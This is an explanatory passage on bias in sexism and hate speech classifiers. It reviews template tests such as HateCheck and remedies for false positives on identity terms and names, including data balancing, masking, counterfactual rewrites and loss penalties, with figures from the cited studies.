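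Their classifier, trained on 4,000 English tweets, had an AUC of 0.717 on real test tweets and 0.634 on the templates. Its accuracy on the test tweets was 72%, two points higher than that of the winner of the competition that the data came from. The false positive equality difference was 17.49, again too high for one model, since the maximum with 12 terms is 6. If 17.49 is a sum over their ten runs, the average distance per term is about 15 points, about the same as for Dixon and colleagues' classifier.

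All 12 terms refer to women, though, so this distance compares "woman" with its synonyms, not with "man" or "neighbour". A classifier that flagged every sentence about women would again get a perfect equality difference. For the errors that matter most here, the false positive rates of the individual terms are more informative than the differences between them.

Nozza and colleagues' label for "___ should be protected" is also debatable. They count it as not misogynous, which is reasonable if misogyny means hate. But a classifier trained to recognise protective or condescending sexism might flag "women should be protected" for good reason. Kirk and colleagues, for example, count the "delicate flowers" sentence as sexist.

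*AMI @ EVALITA2020* (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2020) describes a competition that used the same design to test misogyny classifiers for Italian tweets. In one of the two tasks, half of a system's score came from its AUC on real tweets, and the other half from subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs on 1,908 template sentences with words such as *fidanzata* ("girlfriend") and *moglie* ("wife").

Four teams submitted 11 systems to this task. The best system scored 0.882 and the runner-up 0.818, compared with 0.602 for a simple bag-of-words baseline. The winning team, from Jigsaw, was the only one to address the bias explicitly. It did so by adding Wikipedia sentences that contained some of the test's identity terms, so its score is weak evidence about other terms. All teams had also received 2,014 template sentences for training, so they could prepare for the test's artificial style.

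Many of the remaining errors involved rare words. About 39% of predictions for *nonna* ("grandmother") were wrong, including for the harmless phrase *nonne belle* ("beautiful grandmothers"). For two uncommon verbs meaning "beat up" and "torture", 48% were wrong, and systems failed to flag a sentence saying that a female should be tortured. A word that hardly occurs in the training data can't have become a strong artifact there, so a wrong answer in a template test doesn't always indicate a shortcut and may instead occur because the classifier hasn't learned the word.

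### HateCheck

The frames so far are mostly simple statements of liking or disliking. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) covered a wider range of language in *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate and asked, among other things, what moderation systems get wrong. One answer was that the systems flag people who quote a hateful remark in order to object to it.

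HateCheck contains 3,728 short English texts in 29 sets, each testing one ability. Eighteen sets contain hate in forms such as threats, slurs or altered spellings. The other 11, with 1,165 texts, contain harmless language that resembles hate. Röttger and colleagues wrote these by changing as little as possible in a hateful text ("I love immigrants" instead of "I hate immigrants"). Most texts come from templates filled in with terms for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each text, and Röttger and colleagues removed the few on which more than one annotator disagreed with the intended label, along with other texts from the same templates.

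They tested two BERT models, one trained on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues and one on the Founta tweets. In December 2020 they also tested Perspective, using its score for identity attacks and a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the share of harmless texts that each classifier flagged in eight of the 11 groups:

| Harmless texts | Number | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
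|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement ("I live with two ___") | 126 | 79% | 41% | 16% |
| Positive statement ("I love ___") | 189 | 78% | 47% | 46% |
| Negated hate ("No ___ deserves to die") | 133 | 87% | 88% | 96% |
| Objection that quotes hate | 173 | 73% | 67% | 84% |
| Objection that refers to hate | 141 | 71% | 70% | 82% |
| Slur reclaimed by its targets | 81 | 60% | 67% | 72% |
| Swearing at nobody | 100 | 1% | 0% | 2% |
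| Abuse of an individual ("You make me sick") | 65 | 72% | 45% | 15% |

Perspective handled neutral statements far better than the BERT models did, but it flagged almost every negated sentence. A test with only neutral sentences would have made it look much safer than it was. The results for swearing show that the classifiers didn't react to every strong word, so their trouble with identity terms and slurs was more specific than general caution. (A fourth classifier, SiftNinja, flagged none of the neutral or positive statements. It also missed 91% of the hateful texts.)

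The two BERT models unexpectedly missed a lot of hate against women. On texts that differ only in the group named, most of them hateful, the model trained on the Davidson tweets was right 35% of the time for women and 69–74% of the time for the other groups. The model trained on the Founta tweets also did worse for women than for most groups.

The training data may explain this. Röttger and colleagues treated tweets labelled "offensive" in the Davidson dataset as not hateful, as the dataset's categories imply. If many of those tweets insulted women, the model could have learned to treat words for women as evidence against hate. In HateCheck, it classified all 15 harmless uses of "bitch" as not hateful but flagged every use of two slurs for gay men.

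*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the design to other languages and drops reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of them. It covers ten languages with 36,582 texts, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023).

### Which groups raise the score

In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) used HateCheck to isolate the effect of the group's name. They took 333 templates with one version for each of seven groups, 2,331 texts in total, and subtracted the median score of each template's seven versions from the score of each version. Averaging the differences for each group shows which names lead a classifier to rate otherwise identical sentences as more hateful.

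All five classifiers tested gave higher scores to texts about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to texts about women and disabled people. The largest shift, 33.9 percentage points for texts about Black people, came from ToxDect-roberta, whose developers had tried to reduce its bias.

These shifts compare each group with the other groups, not with a sentence that names no group. "Women" could therefore raise a score compared with "neighbours" and still score below the median of the seven. The averages also combine hateful and harmless sentences, so they don't directly measure false positives.

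The pattern led Perspective to miss hate in a second set of texts, which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written for the same purposes. Perspective caught only 62% of the hateful texts about women, compared with 95% of those about gay people. When it flagged a text as hateful, it was right 98% of the time for texts about women and 90% of the time for texts about gay people.

General hate speech classifiers tend to score texts about women too low, while classifiers trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets score them too high. The training data may explain the difference. In Waseem and Hovy's tweets, "women" appears mostly in sexist messages, while in the general classifiers' data it may appear mostly in messages that annotators considered less serious than racism or homophobia.

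### Harmless messages with negative emotions

Jin and colleagues also asked whether classifiers confuse hate with unpleasant feelings. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the main emotion in each of the texts that GPT-3.5 had written, then compared harmless texts with negative emotions, such as anger or sadness, and harmless texts with positive ones. These are the shares that three classifiers wrongly flagged:

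| Classifier | Negative emotion (523 texts) | Positive emotion (811 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 68% | 9% |
| ToxDect-roberta | 52% | 15% |
| Perspective | 17% | 5% |

The larger version of Llama Guard 3, a newer safety classifier built on a large language model, flagged 6% and 2%.

The difference is large, but emotion may not be the whole cause. Harmless texts with negative emotions include many objections to hate, which often repeat the hateful words, as in "Statements like 'transgender people are freaks' are completely unacceptable." A classifier that reacted only to the quoted words would produce the same pattern. To separate the effect of emotion from that of quoted hate, a tester would need sad or angry texts that don't quote or mention hate, such as a woman's account of losing her job.

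A sexism classifier may pass "I am a woman" but still flag a complaint about mistreatment, such as "I'm tired of men telling women to smile". Tests should include both kinds of sentence.

### From templates to real messages

Real messages are longer and messier than template sentences. Texts in HateCheck's first version averaged about nine words. Borkan and colleagues checked how well template results apply to real text by collecting 1.8 million comments labelled for toxicity. For 450,000 of them, raters also recorded which groups the comment mentioned, so the data include phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of identity terms would miss.

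The real comments showed more bias than the templates, with lower AUCs and larger differences between groups, but the groups with the worst results were broadly the same. This supports using templates to find which terms cause trouble, but a good result on them doesn't show that a classifier is unbiased. For Perspective's first model, the bias was stronger in comments under 100 characters than in the whole collection, so a single figure from real comments doesn't apply to all lengths.

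The number of sentences in a template test can also make its results look more precise than they are, because adding identity terms produces more sentences but no new contexts. HateCheck's 126 neutral statements, for example, appear to be 18 frames filled with seven groups each. If the wording of one frame triggers a false positive, the classifier may make the same error for all seven groups.

Testers choose the terms by hand, so they can miss words that a classifier handles badly. Godoy and Tommasel (2021), in *Is My Model Biased?*, tried to find such words automatically in three misogyny datasets. One method ranked words by how unevenly they occurred across the two classes, and another by the score a trained classifier gave to the word alone. For the tweets that Nozza and colleagues had used, the two top-five lists shared only the word "bitch". A third method estimated how much each word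 contributed to the classifier's actual predictions, and found that some of the unevenly distributed words contributed very little.

Automatically generated lists also mix insults such as "whore" with neutral words such as "lady", so someone still has to decide which words belong in a harmless sentence.

The error rates in a template test depend on which frames its designers included. Perspective flagged 52% of HateCheck's harmless texts, but 27% of all the harmless texts are objections to hate, which must be far rarer among real messages. A test with more swearing and fewer objections would have produced a much lower rate for the same classifier. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness, and they recommend using HateCheck to supplement tests on real messages.

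Tests on real messages have a similar problem if the messages come from focused sampling. Godoy and Tommasel measured false positive rates of 27–68% for five simple classifiers on tweets. But 46% of the tweets in that test set were misogynous, so its harmless tweets are probably not typical either.

A website could measure its own error rate for messages about women by paying people to label a random sample of messages containing words for women. If 2% of 1,000 such messages are sexist, the other 980 are enough to measure a false positive rate of 10% to within about two percentage points.

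## Changing the training data

When tests show that a classifier over-flags messages containing a certain name or identity term, the most direct remedy is to change the messages it learns from. A developer can add harmless examples that contain the word, hide the word, or rewrite or relabel messages. Evaluating any of these remedies requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate, because raising the classifier's threshold would also reduce false positives, but it would miss more sexist messages.

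### Adding harmless messages

Balancing means adding harmless messages that contain a skewed word until the word no longer predicts the label. If the word occurs in $S$ sexist and $H$ harmless messages, and a share $p$ of the whole dataset is sexist, the number to add is

$$S\,\frac{1-p}{p}-H.$$

In the word-count example, the invented woman's name occurs in 140 sexist and 60 harmless messages, in a dataset of 10,000 that is 30% sexist. Adding about 267 harmless messages containing the name would lower its likelihood ratio from 5.4 to about 1.

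Dixon and colleagues balanced the most skewed identity terms in their Wikipedia comments by adding harmless text that contained them. Toxic comments tend to be short and the neural network was sensitive to length, so they balanced each term separately within each range of lengths. The skew existed because harmless comments containing these terms were hard to find, so they used passages from Wikipedia articles instead and assumed these were harmless. They labelled 1,000 of the passages as a check, and 99.5% were harmless.

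The researchers added 4,620 passages to a training set of 127,820 comments. By the formula above, "gay" alone would have needed roughly 3,200. The AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on template sentences and hardly changed on ordinary comments (0.960 before, 0.959 after). Adding 4,620 random passages instead lowered the template AUC to 0.946, so the gain did not come from extra text alone.

Wiegand and colleagues also proposed adding harmless messages. This should be easy for topic words, because random tweets about football or sport are rarely abusive and a developer could label them all harmless with few errors. It is harder for a name like Kat's, because a random sample of tweets about her would contain a lot of abuse, so someone would have to label each tweet.

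Nozza and colleagues tried balancing the training data for misogyny with extra tweets from Waseem and Hovy's collection. They also trained control models on the same number of randomly chosen tweets. The equality differences in the table measure how much error rates vary between synonyms of "woman", so lower values are better.

| Training data | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | AUC on real tweets | AUC on templates |
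|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.49 | 20.64 | 0.717 | 0.634 |
| Balanced | 9.61 | 18.65 | 0.705 | 0.642 |
| Random control | 11.44 | 26.28 | 0.713 | 0.640 |
| Balanced by length | 8.80 | 12.42 | 0.700 | 0.644 |
| Random control for length | 12.18 | 26.90 | 0.714 | 0.638 |

The random tweets produced 61–77% of the improvement in the false positive measure, so most of that improvement had little to do with balancing particular words. Balancing did help with the false negative measure, which the random tweets made worse.

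The false positive rate fell for every term, but false negative rates rose. Nozza and colleagues suggest that this happened because they added only harmless examples. A higher threshold would therefore have produced part of the effect. The AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, rose by about 0.01 on the templates and fell by 0.01 to 0.02 on real tweets. In their conclusion, Nozza and colleagues write that both false positive and false negative rates fell, which contradicts their own discussion of the results.

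### Swapping gendered words

Gender swapping adds a copy of each training message with the gendered words reversed, so "she" becomes "he" and "mother" becomes "father". The copy keeps the original label. Park and colleagues did this for their classifiers of sexist tweets, using word pairs that crowdworkers had identified. These are the results for three types of neural network, before and after:

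| Network | Gap in FPR between female and male words | AUC on real tweets | AUC on templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 26 → 10 points | 0.906 → 0.898 | 0.635 → 0.676 |
| Recurrent (GRU) | 25 → 4 points | 0.887 → 0.879 | 0.633 → 0.657 |
| GRU with attention | 31 → 10 points | 0.890 → 0.879 | 0.631 → 0.667 |

The gap shrinks by 60% or more, while AUC falls by only about 0.01. But the classifiers were still poor at telling abusive template sentences from harmless ones, possibly because of how swapping works.

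Suppose that half of a dataset is sexist, that "woman" appears in 80 sexist and 20 harmless messages, and that "man" appears in 10 sexist and 30 harmless ones. After gender-swapped copies are added, each word appears in 90 sexist and 50 harmless messages. The sexist share falls from 80% to 64% for "woman" and rises from 25% to 64% for "man", so both words now predict sexism equally. Part of the reduction in the gap may therefore come from new false positives about men. Park and colleagues report only the gap, so we can't tell from their figures whether this happened.

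Swapping gender terms also produces doubtful labels. "Women belong in the kitchen" becomes "Men belong in the kitchen" but keeps its sexist label, which is wrong if the definition covers only sexism against women.

Swapping gendered words doesn't remove a false signal from a name like "Kat", because the list of word pairs doesn't include it. The review *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) describes a version of swapping that also replaces names with placeholders, so "Mary likes her mother Jan" becomes "E1 likes his father E2". According to the review, the word list can take a lot of work to build for large or varied datasets.

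### Masking names and identity terms

Hiding names also works without the swap. *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* replaces words with more general categories, so that a classifier can't associate a label with a specific name. The paper compares several ways of doing this on about 96,000 Wikipedia comments and about 24,000 tweets, and reports that generalising improved classification. Garg and colleagues list "blindness" to identity terms as one of three remedies for toxicity classifiers.

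If a developer replaces all names with one tag, both in training and in use, the classifier can no longer tell Kat from any other contestant. It will pass a swap test automatically, as long as the software finds every name. However, the tag takes on the average association of the names it replaces. If viewers mostly name contestants to insult them, and annotators label the insults sexist, the classifier will treat the tag as a sign of sexism.

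Name-finding software makes mistakes too, and the tag erases whatever meaning a name carries, as in a comparison to Hitler.

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, tested whether all misleading words should get the same treatment. They used four hate speech datasets, from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront, choosing ones whose builders had avoided sampling by keyword or author. They ranked word pieces by PMI with the hateful class, averaged the rankings over the four platforms, and had two annotators sort the top 200 into four types:

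| | Names or describes a minority | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible evidence of hate | slurs | "hate", "kill", "stupid" |
| Spurious | "women", "jews", "gay", "muslim" | "people", "country", "kids" |

(They call all four types artifacts, although slurs and words like "kill" often predict hate for good reason.)

They then removed or masked the spurious words in the training data and fine-tuned BERT on the result. Masking replaced each spurious word with a reserved placeholder that never appears in the test messages. They also tried training on only one third of the examples, those for which an ordinary model's predictions had varied most.

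The table shows averages calculated from their results for the 12 combinations in which the training and test data came from different platforms. The FPR covers only messages that contain one of the spurious identity terms.

| Training data | Macro F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.640 | 23.6% |
| Identity terms removed | 0.626 | 17.2% |
| Identity terms masked | 0.620 | 11.8% |
| Other spurious words removed | 0.639 | 25.6% |
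| Other spurious words masked | 0.639 | 23.2% |
| Most ambiguous third only | 0.628 | 26.0% |

Masking identity terms halved the false positive rate, while removing them reduced it about half as much. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest an explanation. If "women" is removed from "women are stupid", the classifier associates the remaining words with hate instead. With masking, it associates the placeholder with hate, which does no harm because the placeholder never occurs in real messages.

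Masking lowered macro F1 by 0.02 on average. The largest drop was for the model trained on Reddit and tested on Stormfront, from 0.70 to 0.63. That model's false positive rate also fell, from 16% to 7%. The paper doesn't report false negative rates, but a lower F1 combined with fewer false positives suggests that the models missed more hate. The loss could be worse for sexism, because a classifier trained without the word "women" has little chance of learning when the word is necessary to the meaning.

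Hiding the other spurious words made little difference, and Ramponi and Tonelli conclude that better performance across platforms requires changes to the model. Their result is little evidence about name artifacts, though, because averaging over four platforms lowers the rank of any word that matters on only one. The name of a contestant on an Australian cooking show would never have reached the top 200.

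They also propose that every dataset come with an "artifacts statement" listing the words that best predict each class, how the builders defined the class, and how they calculated the list. Writing one takes almost no work. In Waseem and Hovy's data, it might have revealed "kat" as a predictor of sexism, but only if the builders had listed the words for sexism and racism separately.

### Randomising names

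Two remedies adapt the swap test of Prabhakaran and colleagues to reduce a classifier's sensitivity to particular names. One replaces each name in the training data with a random name of the same gender. The other leaves the training data unchanged and averages the classifier's scores over many names.

Randomising names spreads one person's association with sexist messages across everyone named. Suppose that 2,000 messages in the invented dataset name a woman, and 700 of them (35%) are sexist. If the names are shuffled, about 35% of the messages containing each name are sexist, and each name's likelihood ratio is about 1.26. The woman whose ratio had been 5.4 benefits greatly, but the others may become slightly worse off. Unlike placeholders, random names keep the text natural, and the classifier can classify new messages without name-finding software.

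Averaging requires that software every time the classifier runs, and averaging over 20 names takes 20 times the computation. It also makes scores consistent but not necessarily correct. The scores for the four versions of "I hate Justin Timberlake" average 0.78, so a moderator with a removal threshold of 0.75 would remove all four instead of two. If a classifier scores every woman's name too high, the average over women's names will also be too high.

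### Rewriting sexist messages

Unlike balancing and masking, counterfactual rewriting does not require a list of suspect words, because it changes only what makes a message sexist.

Samory and colleagues asked crowdworkers to remove the sexism from messages with as few changes as possible. For example, a worker given "women are usually not as smart as men" could delete "not" or replace "smart" with "tall". The workers produced 2,247 rewrites of 1,303 messages and earned 20 cents per rewrite. Samory and colleagues then had raters label the rewrites and discarded the 2.3% still judged sexist.

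Samory and colleagues first used the rewrites to make a harder test. They replaced all the non-sexist messages in their test sets with rewrites, so a classifier could no longer succeed by recognising the topic. A logistic regression trained on the relabelled tweets scored about 90% F1 on ordinary test messages but below 70% on the new test.

They then replaced half the non-sexist messages in the training data with rewrites, keeping the size and class balance the same. The models trained this way performed well on the harder test and at least as well as before on ordinary messages. They also caught more of the original sexist messages, by 1 to 10% depending on the dataset, so they hadn't just learned to recognise rewrites. On statements from psychological questionnaires, which are unlike the tweets it was trained on, BERT improved only from 0.60 to 0.63.

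The word weights of the logistic regression changed as well. These are the five strongest for each class:

| | Towards "sexist" | Towards "not sexist" |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | "sexist" 3.83, "girl" 2.94, "rt" 2.89, "man" 2.05, "not" 1.80 | "love" −1.28, "people" −1.11, "kat" −1.07, "happy" −0.78, "without" −0.78 |
| With rewrites | "sexist" 4.57, "girl" 3.28, "women" 3.19, "man" 2.80, "girls" 1.63 | "people" −1.77, "kid" −1.26, "person" −1.12, "love" −1.02, "racist" −0.89 |

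"Kat" and the retweet marker "rt" no longer appear. Rewriting should generally weaken such artifacts because incidental words appear in both the original and the rewritten version. If a worker changes "Kat belongs in the kitchen" to "Kat belongs in the final", the name occurs once in each class and doesn't help the classifier distinguish between them.

The reason is probably simpler for "kat". After the relabelling, hardly any sexist tweets named Kat, so there can't have been many such pairs. Many non-sexist tweets did name her, but Samory and colleagues had replaced half of that class with rewrites. Adding other non-sexist material might have had the same effect. The name may also still have a nonzero weight, since the table shows only that the weight is no stronger than −0.89.

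### Rewrites that change the gender word

Samory and colleagues welcomed the new list as more general. It also has gender words on one side and gender-neutral words on the other. The weight of "women" rose from at most 1.80 to 3.19. At a TF-IDF value of 0.5, the word now multiplies the odds of a "sexist" label by about 4.9, compared with at most 2.5 before.

The likely cause is that the quickest way to make a message non-sexist is often to remove the mention of women. For example, one worker might change "Women can't drive" to "Women can drive", and another might change it to "People can't drive". In the first pair, "women" appears in both classes and loses its predictive value. In the second, it appears only in the sexist message, and the rest of the sentence is identical. Training on a hundred pairs of the second kind teaches the classifier to associate "women" with sexism and "people"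 with its absence. This association is partly a new artifact, created by how the workers edited. The same edits still weaken an artifact like Kat's name, provided that the workers leave the name unchanged.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested whether this leads to more false positives. They compared classifiers trained with and without rewrites on two sets of messages with gendered words, 2,224 tweets from the EXIST competition and 509 HateCheck texts about women. Neither set contained rewrites.

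| Test set | Classifier | Training data | Macro F1 | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIST | Logistic regression | originals | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| EXIST | Logistic regression | with rewrites | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| EXIST | BERT | originals | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| EXIST | BERT | with rewrites | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| HateCheck | Logistic regression | originals | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| HateCheck | Logistic regression | with rewrites | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
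| HateCheck | BERT | originals | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| HateCheck | BERT | with rewrites | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

In every comparison, the rewrites raised both macro F1 and the false positive rate. On EXIST, BERT caught about 365 more sexist tweets and flagged about 220 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile in a test set where more than half the tweets are sexist, but not on a platform where 2% are. At the same error rates, out of 10,000 messages with gendered words on such a platform, BERT would catch 62 more sexist messages and flag about 2,060 more harmless ones.

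Some of the change probably comes from BERT simply flagging more texts, whether hateful or not. On HateCheck, BERT trained on originals flagged 43% of the hateful texts and 32% of the harmless ones. With rewrites it flagged 59% and 49%, so the gap barely changed, from 11 points to 10. On EXIST the gap grew from 20 points to 30, so BERT did get better at telling the classes apart there. Sen and colleagues give no AUCs, so it is hard to say how the original model would have done with a lower threshold.

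One result for hate speech fits the explanation about edits. A BERT model trained with rewrites from another project cut its false positive rate on the whole of HateCheck from 24% to 8%, while also missing less hate. Most of those rewrites changed words for feelings, as in turning "hate" into "adore", and the model learned to accept sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims". That project also had rewrites in both directions, from hateful to harmless and back, whereas the sexism data had only rewrites that removed sexism. (On real tweets with identity terms, the hate speech model's false positive rate rose from 36% to 43%, so the benefit didn't carry over.)

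Sen and colleagues also used word lists to separate edits to gender or identity words from more general edits, such as adding a negation. They trained BERT on each kind and on an equal mix of the two, with edited texts making up 20% of the data. On HateCheck, the models trained on edits to gender or identity words had the highest false positive rates, for both sexism and hate speech. The mix lowered the rate for hate speech without reducing F1. On EXIST there was no clear order, so the case for mixing is weaker for sexism than the paper's abstract suggests.

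Anyone commissioning new rewrites could ask for two versions of each message, with at least one keeping the word "women". Rewrites that turn harmless messages about women into sexist ones would also help.

### Separate labels for gender, tone and sexism

Rewritten messages keep the original messages' labels. In *BeyondGender*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that existing datasets label too much as sexist, including debates about gender equality and swearing at someone for bad behaviour, and that this causes false positives. They built a dataset of about 21,100 English and Chinese comments, 4,800 of them from Kirk and colleagues' data, and labelled them under narrower rules. Hostility towards an individual counts as sexist only if it extends to their gender in general. A gendered insult provoked by something unrelated to gender does not count.

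Under these rules, "How annoying is this Kat" is clearly not sexist. The tweet that calls her a "#crazybitch" might not be either, although Samory and colleagues count gendered name-calling as sexist wording in their codebook. Narrower rules therefore prevent some false positives by excluding messages that other researchers would want a classifier to catch.

Luo and colleagues also labeled each sexist comment for the gender it targets, whether its tone is hostile or mild, and whether it expresses misogyny or misandry (contempt for men). They did not add these labels to the roughly 13,400 other comments, which would include any non-sexist insults to women. Labeling those comments too could in principle separate insults from sexism in the training data, because annotators could record that a message is hostile to a woman without calling it sexist.

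Their experiments don't show whether the new labels reduce shortcuts, since they never compare models trained on the old and new labels. On English comments, BERT and ChatGPT also did little or no better than a program that always answers "sexist" would. Alpaca labeled every test comment "not sexist" and was right 24% of the time, so 76% of the comments are sexist. Always answering "sexist" would therefore give an accuracy of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.86 for the sexist class. BERT scored 0.76 and 0.85, and ChatGPT 0.78 and 0.86.

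The tone labels did reveal a problem in Chinese, where five of six models wrongly predicted misogyny more often when a sexist but non-misogynous comment was hostile than when it was mild. ChatGPT made this error on 75% of the hostile comments and 64% of the mild ones. Luo and colleagues describe the same pattern for English, but their English figures for misogyny sometimes show the reverse.

### Generated messages

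A language model can write training messages more cheaply than people can. Casula and Tonelli, in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (2025), started with 1,000 labelled posts and added up to 30,000 generated ones. They had models such as Llama 3.1 write hateful and harmless posts, and in some runs they specified the group to write about. They kept a generated post only if a classifier trained on the 1,000 real posts gave it the intended label.

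For comparison, they made 30,000 altered copies of the real posts by replacing words with synonyms or by inserting, swapping or deleting words at random. They trained the same type of classifier on each collection. The table gives the F1 for the hateful class. The row for generated posts shows the best result in each column from any generation method.

| Training data | All posts | Posts about gender | HateCheck texts about women |
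|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real posts | 0.652 | 0.635 | 0.142 |
| With generated posts | 0.709 | 0.682 | 0.297 |
| With random word edits | 0.714 | 0.687 | 0.400 |

The random edits did better even though they often produce clumsy sentences. Realism didn't seem to matter much for generated posts either. In one setting, human annotators judged none of T5's posts realistic, yet the classifier trained on them was among the better ones. An earlier paper, *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2024), reports that mixing random edits with generated posts worked best, with an F1 of 0.722 for all posts and 0.695 for posts about gender. Generating the text took about 500 hours of computing, which is a lot for a gain of 0.008 over random edits.

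These are F1 scores, so they don't show whether false positives fell. There is reason to doubt that they did, because random edits preserve artifacts in the original data. If 70% of the messages that name a woman are sexist, about 70% of their altered copies will be too.

A more serious flaw is that the filter for generated posts can discard the examples that would correct the classifier's shortcut. If the first classifier flags anything that mentions women, and the language model writes a harmless post about women, the classifier's label won't match the intended one and the filter discards the post. A developer who wants generated text to reduce false positives should have people check the posts where the two labels differ and keep the harmless ones.

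## Changing how the model is trained

A developer who can't fix the training data can change what training minimises, which is normally the average loss. For one message the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A probability of 90% means a loss of 0.11, and 10% means a loss of 2.30. Some methods add a penalty to this loss, and others give certain messages more weight in the average.

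A method that makes a classifier ignore words for women may also make it miss abuse of women, which some models already do. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports that one language model missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups.

### Penalising the importance of listed words

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, penalised a classifier for relying on words from a list:

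$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\alpha\sum_{w}\phi(w)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary loss, the sum covers the listed words in the message, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance $\phi(w)$ measures how much the word raises the log-odds of "hate". Occlusion, the simplest version, computes it as the message's score minus its score with the word masked.

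Here are two invented examples for a sexism classifier, with "women" on the list and $\alpha=0.1$:

| Message | Correct label | Log-odds of "sexist" | With "women" masked | Importance | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bus was full of women" | not sexist | 0.4 | −1.6 | 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| "Women can't drive" | sexist | 1.4 | −0.6 | 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Reducing the importance to 0.5 would lower the penalty to 0.025. For the bus message, training can do this by lowering the full score to −1.1, which corrects the false positive. For the other message, it can leave the full score at 1.4 and raise the score of "___ can't drive" to 0.9. The classifier would then probably flag "Learners can't drive" too.

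The main version of Kennedy and colleagues' method should soften this side effect. It replaces the words around an identity term with others that a language model suggests, and averages the term's effect over these contexts. "Women" can still raise the score in some contexts, as long as its average effect is close to zero.

They fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab and listed 25 words that a simpler classifier had weighted heavily, including "women" and "muslim". To measure false positives, they used 12,500 New York Times articles containing these words and assumed that none were hateful. The table's false positive rates on Gab are estimates from their precision and recall.

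| Training | FPR on news | FPR on Gab | Hate missed on Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 9% | 33% |
| Listed words removed | 10% | 9% | 40% |
| Occlusion penalty, $\alpha=0.1$ | 11% | 14% | 30% |
| Averaged penalty, $\alpha=0.1$ | 17% | 9% | 31% |
| Averaged penalty, $\alpha=1$ | 10% | 12% | 31% |

The strong averaged penalty reduced false positives on news as much as deleting the words did, without missing more hate. But it seems to have flagged more harmless posts on Gab, where a moderator would use the classifier.

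Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran Kennedy and colleagues' experiments. On Gab, the weaker averaged penalty cut the false positive rate on news from 30% to 25% and the share of hate speech missed from 42% to 34%. In models trained on Stormfront data, the strong penalty raised the false positive rate from 8% to 9% and the share of hate speech missed from 42% to 48%. For those models, Kennedy and colleagues had reported a fall in false positives from 8% to 5%, with no change in missed hate speech. Results varied by several points between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

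A developer who suspected that the classifier was treating "Kat" as a sign of sexism could add the name to the list of penalized terms. This would carry little risk because the name is rarely necessary to a comment's meaning, but the method can't catch names that nobody has listed.

### Spreading attention without a word list

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, proposed a penalty that applies to every word. BERT builds its representation of a word as a weighted average over all the words in the message, with weights that add up to 1. If "girl" puts nearly all its weight on itself, its representation hardly depends on the rest of the sentence. Entropy measures how widely word $i$ spreads its weights $a_{ij}$:

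$$H_i=-\sum_j a_{ij}\ln a_{ij},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}-\alpha\sum_{\ell}H^{\ell}$$

$H^{\ell}$ is the average entropy of the words in layer $\ell$ of the network. The minus sign rewards high entropy, so training favours representations that draw on more of the sentence. In a four-word message, equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, while a weight of 0.97 on one word and 0.01 on each of the others gives 0.17. (Attanasio and colleagues first pass the weights through a function that evens them out, which narrows this difference to 1.39 against 1.28.)

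They tested the method on the misogyny tweets and template sentences that Nozza and colleagues had used, and compared it with Kennedy and colleagues' penalty:

| Training | Subgroup AUC, templates | BPSN AUC, templates | F1 for misogyny, real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.710 | 0.666 | 0.702 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.801 | 0.752 | 0.708 |
| Importance penalty | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.605 |
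| Importance penalty without "women" and "woman" | 0.686 | 0.674 | 0.437 |

Attanasio and colleagues conclude from the drop to 0.437 that word lists are fragile. But "women" and "woman" were the only listed words that appeared in the evaluation data. Without them on the list, the penalty should have had little effect, and the classifier should have scored about as well as ordinary BERT. Unstable training may partly explain the drop, since results varied much more between runs with the importance penalty than with the entropy penalty.

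It is also unclear which errors the entropy penalty reduced. Attanasio and colleagues report that the false negative rate fell by 15.04% on average, but in the same passage they describe false positives as hateful messages that a classifier misses. Their F1 scores allow a rough estimate:

| Test | Training | FPR | Misogyny missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Ordinary BERT | 56% | 25% |
| Templates | Entropy penalty | 57% | 14% |
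| Real tweets | Ordinary BERT | 37% | 22% |
| Real tweets | Entropy penalty | 34% | 23% |

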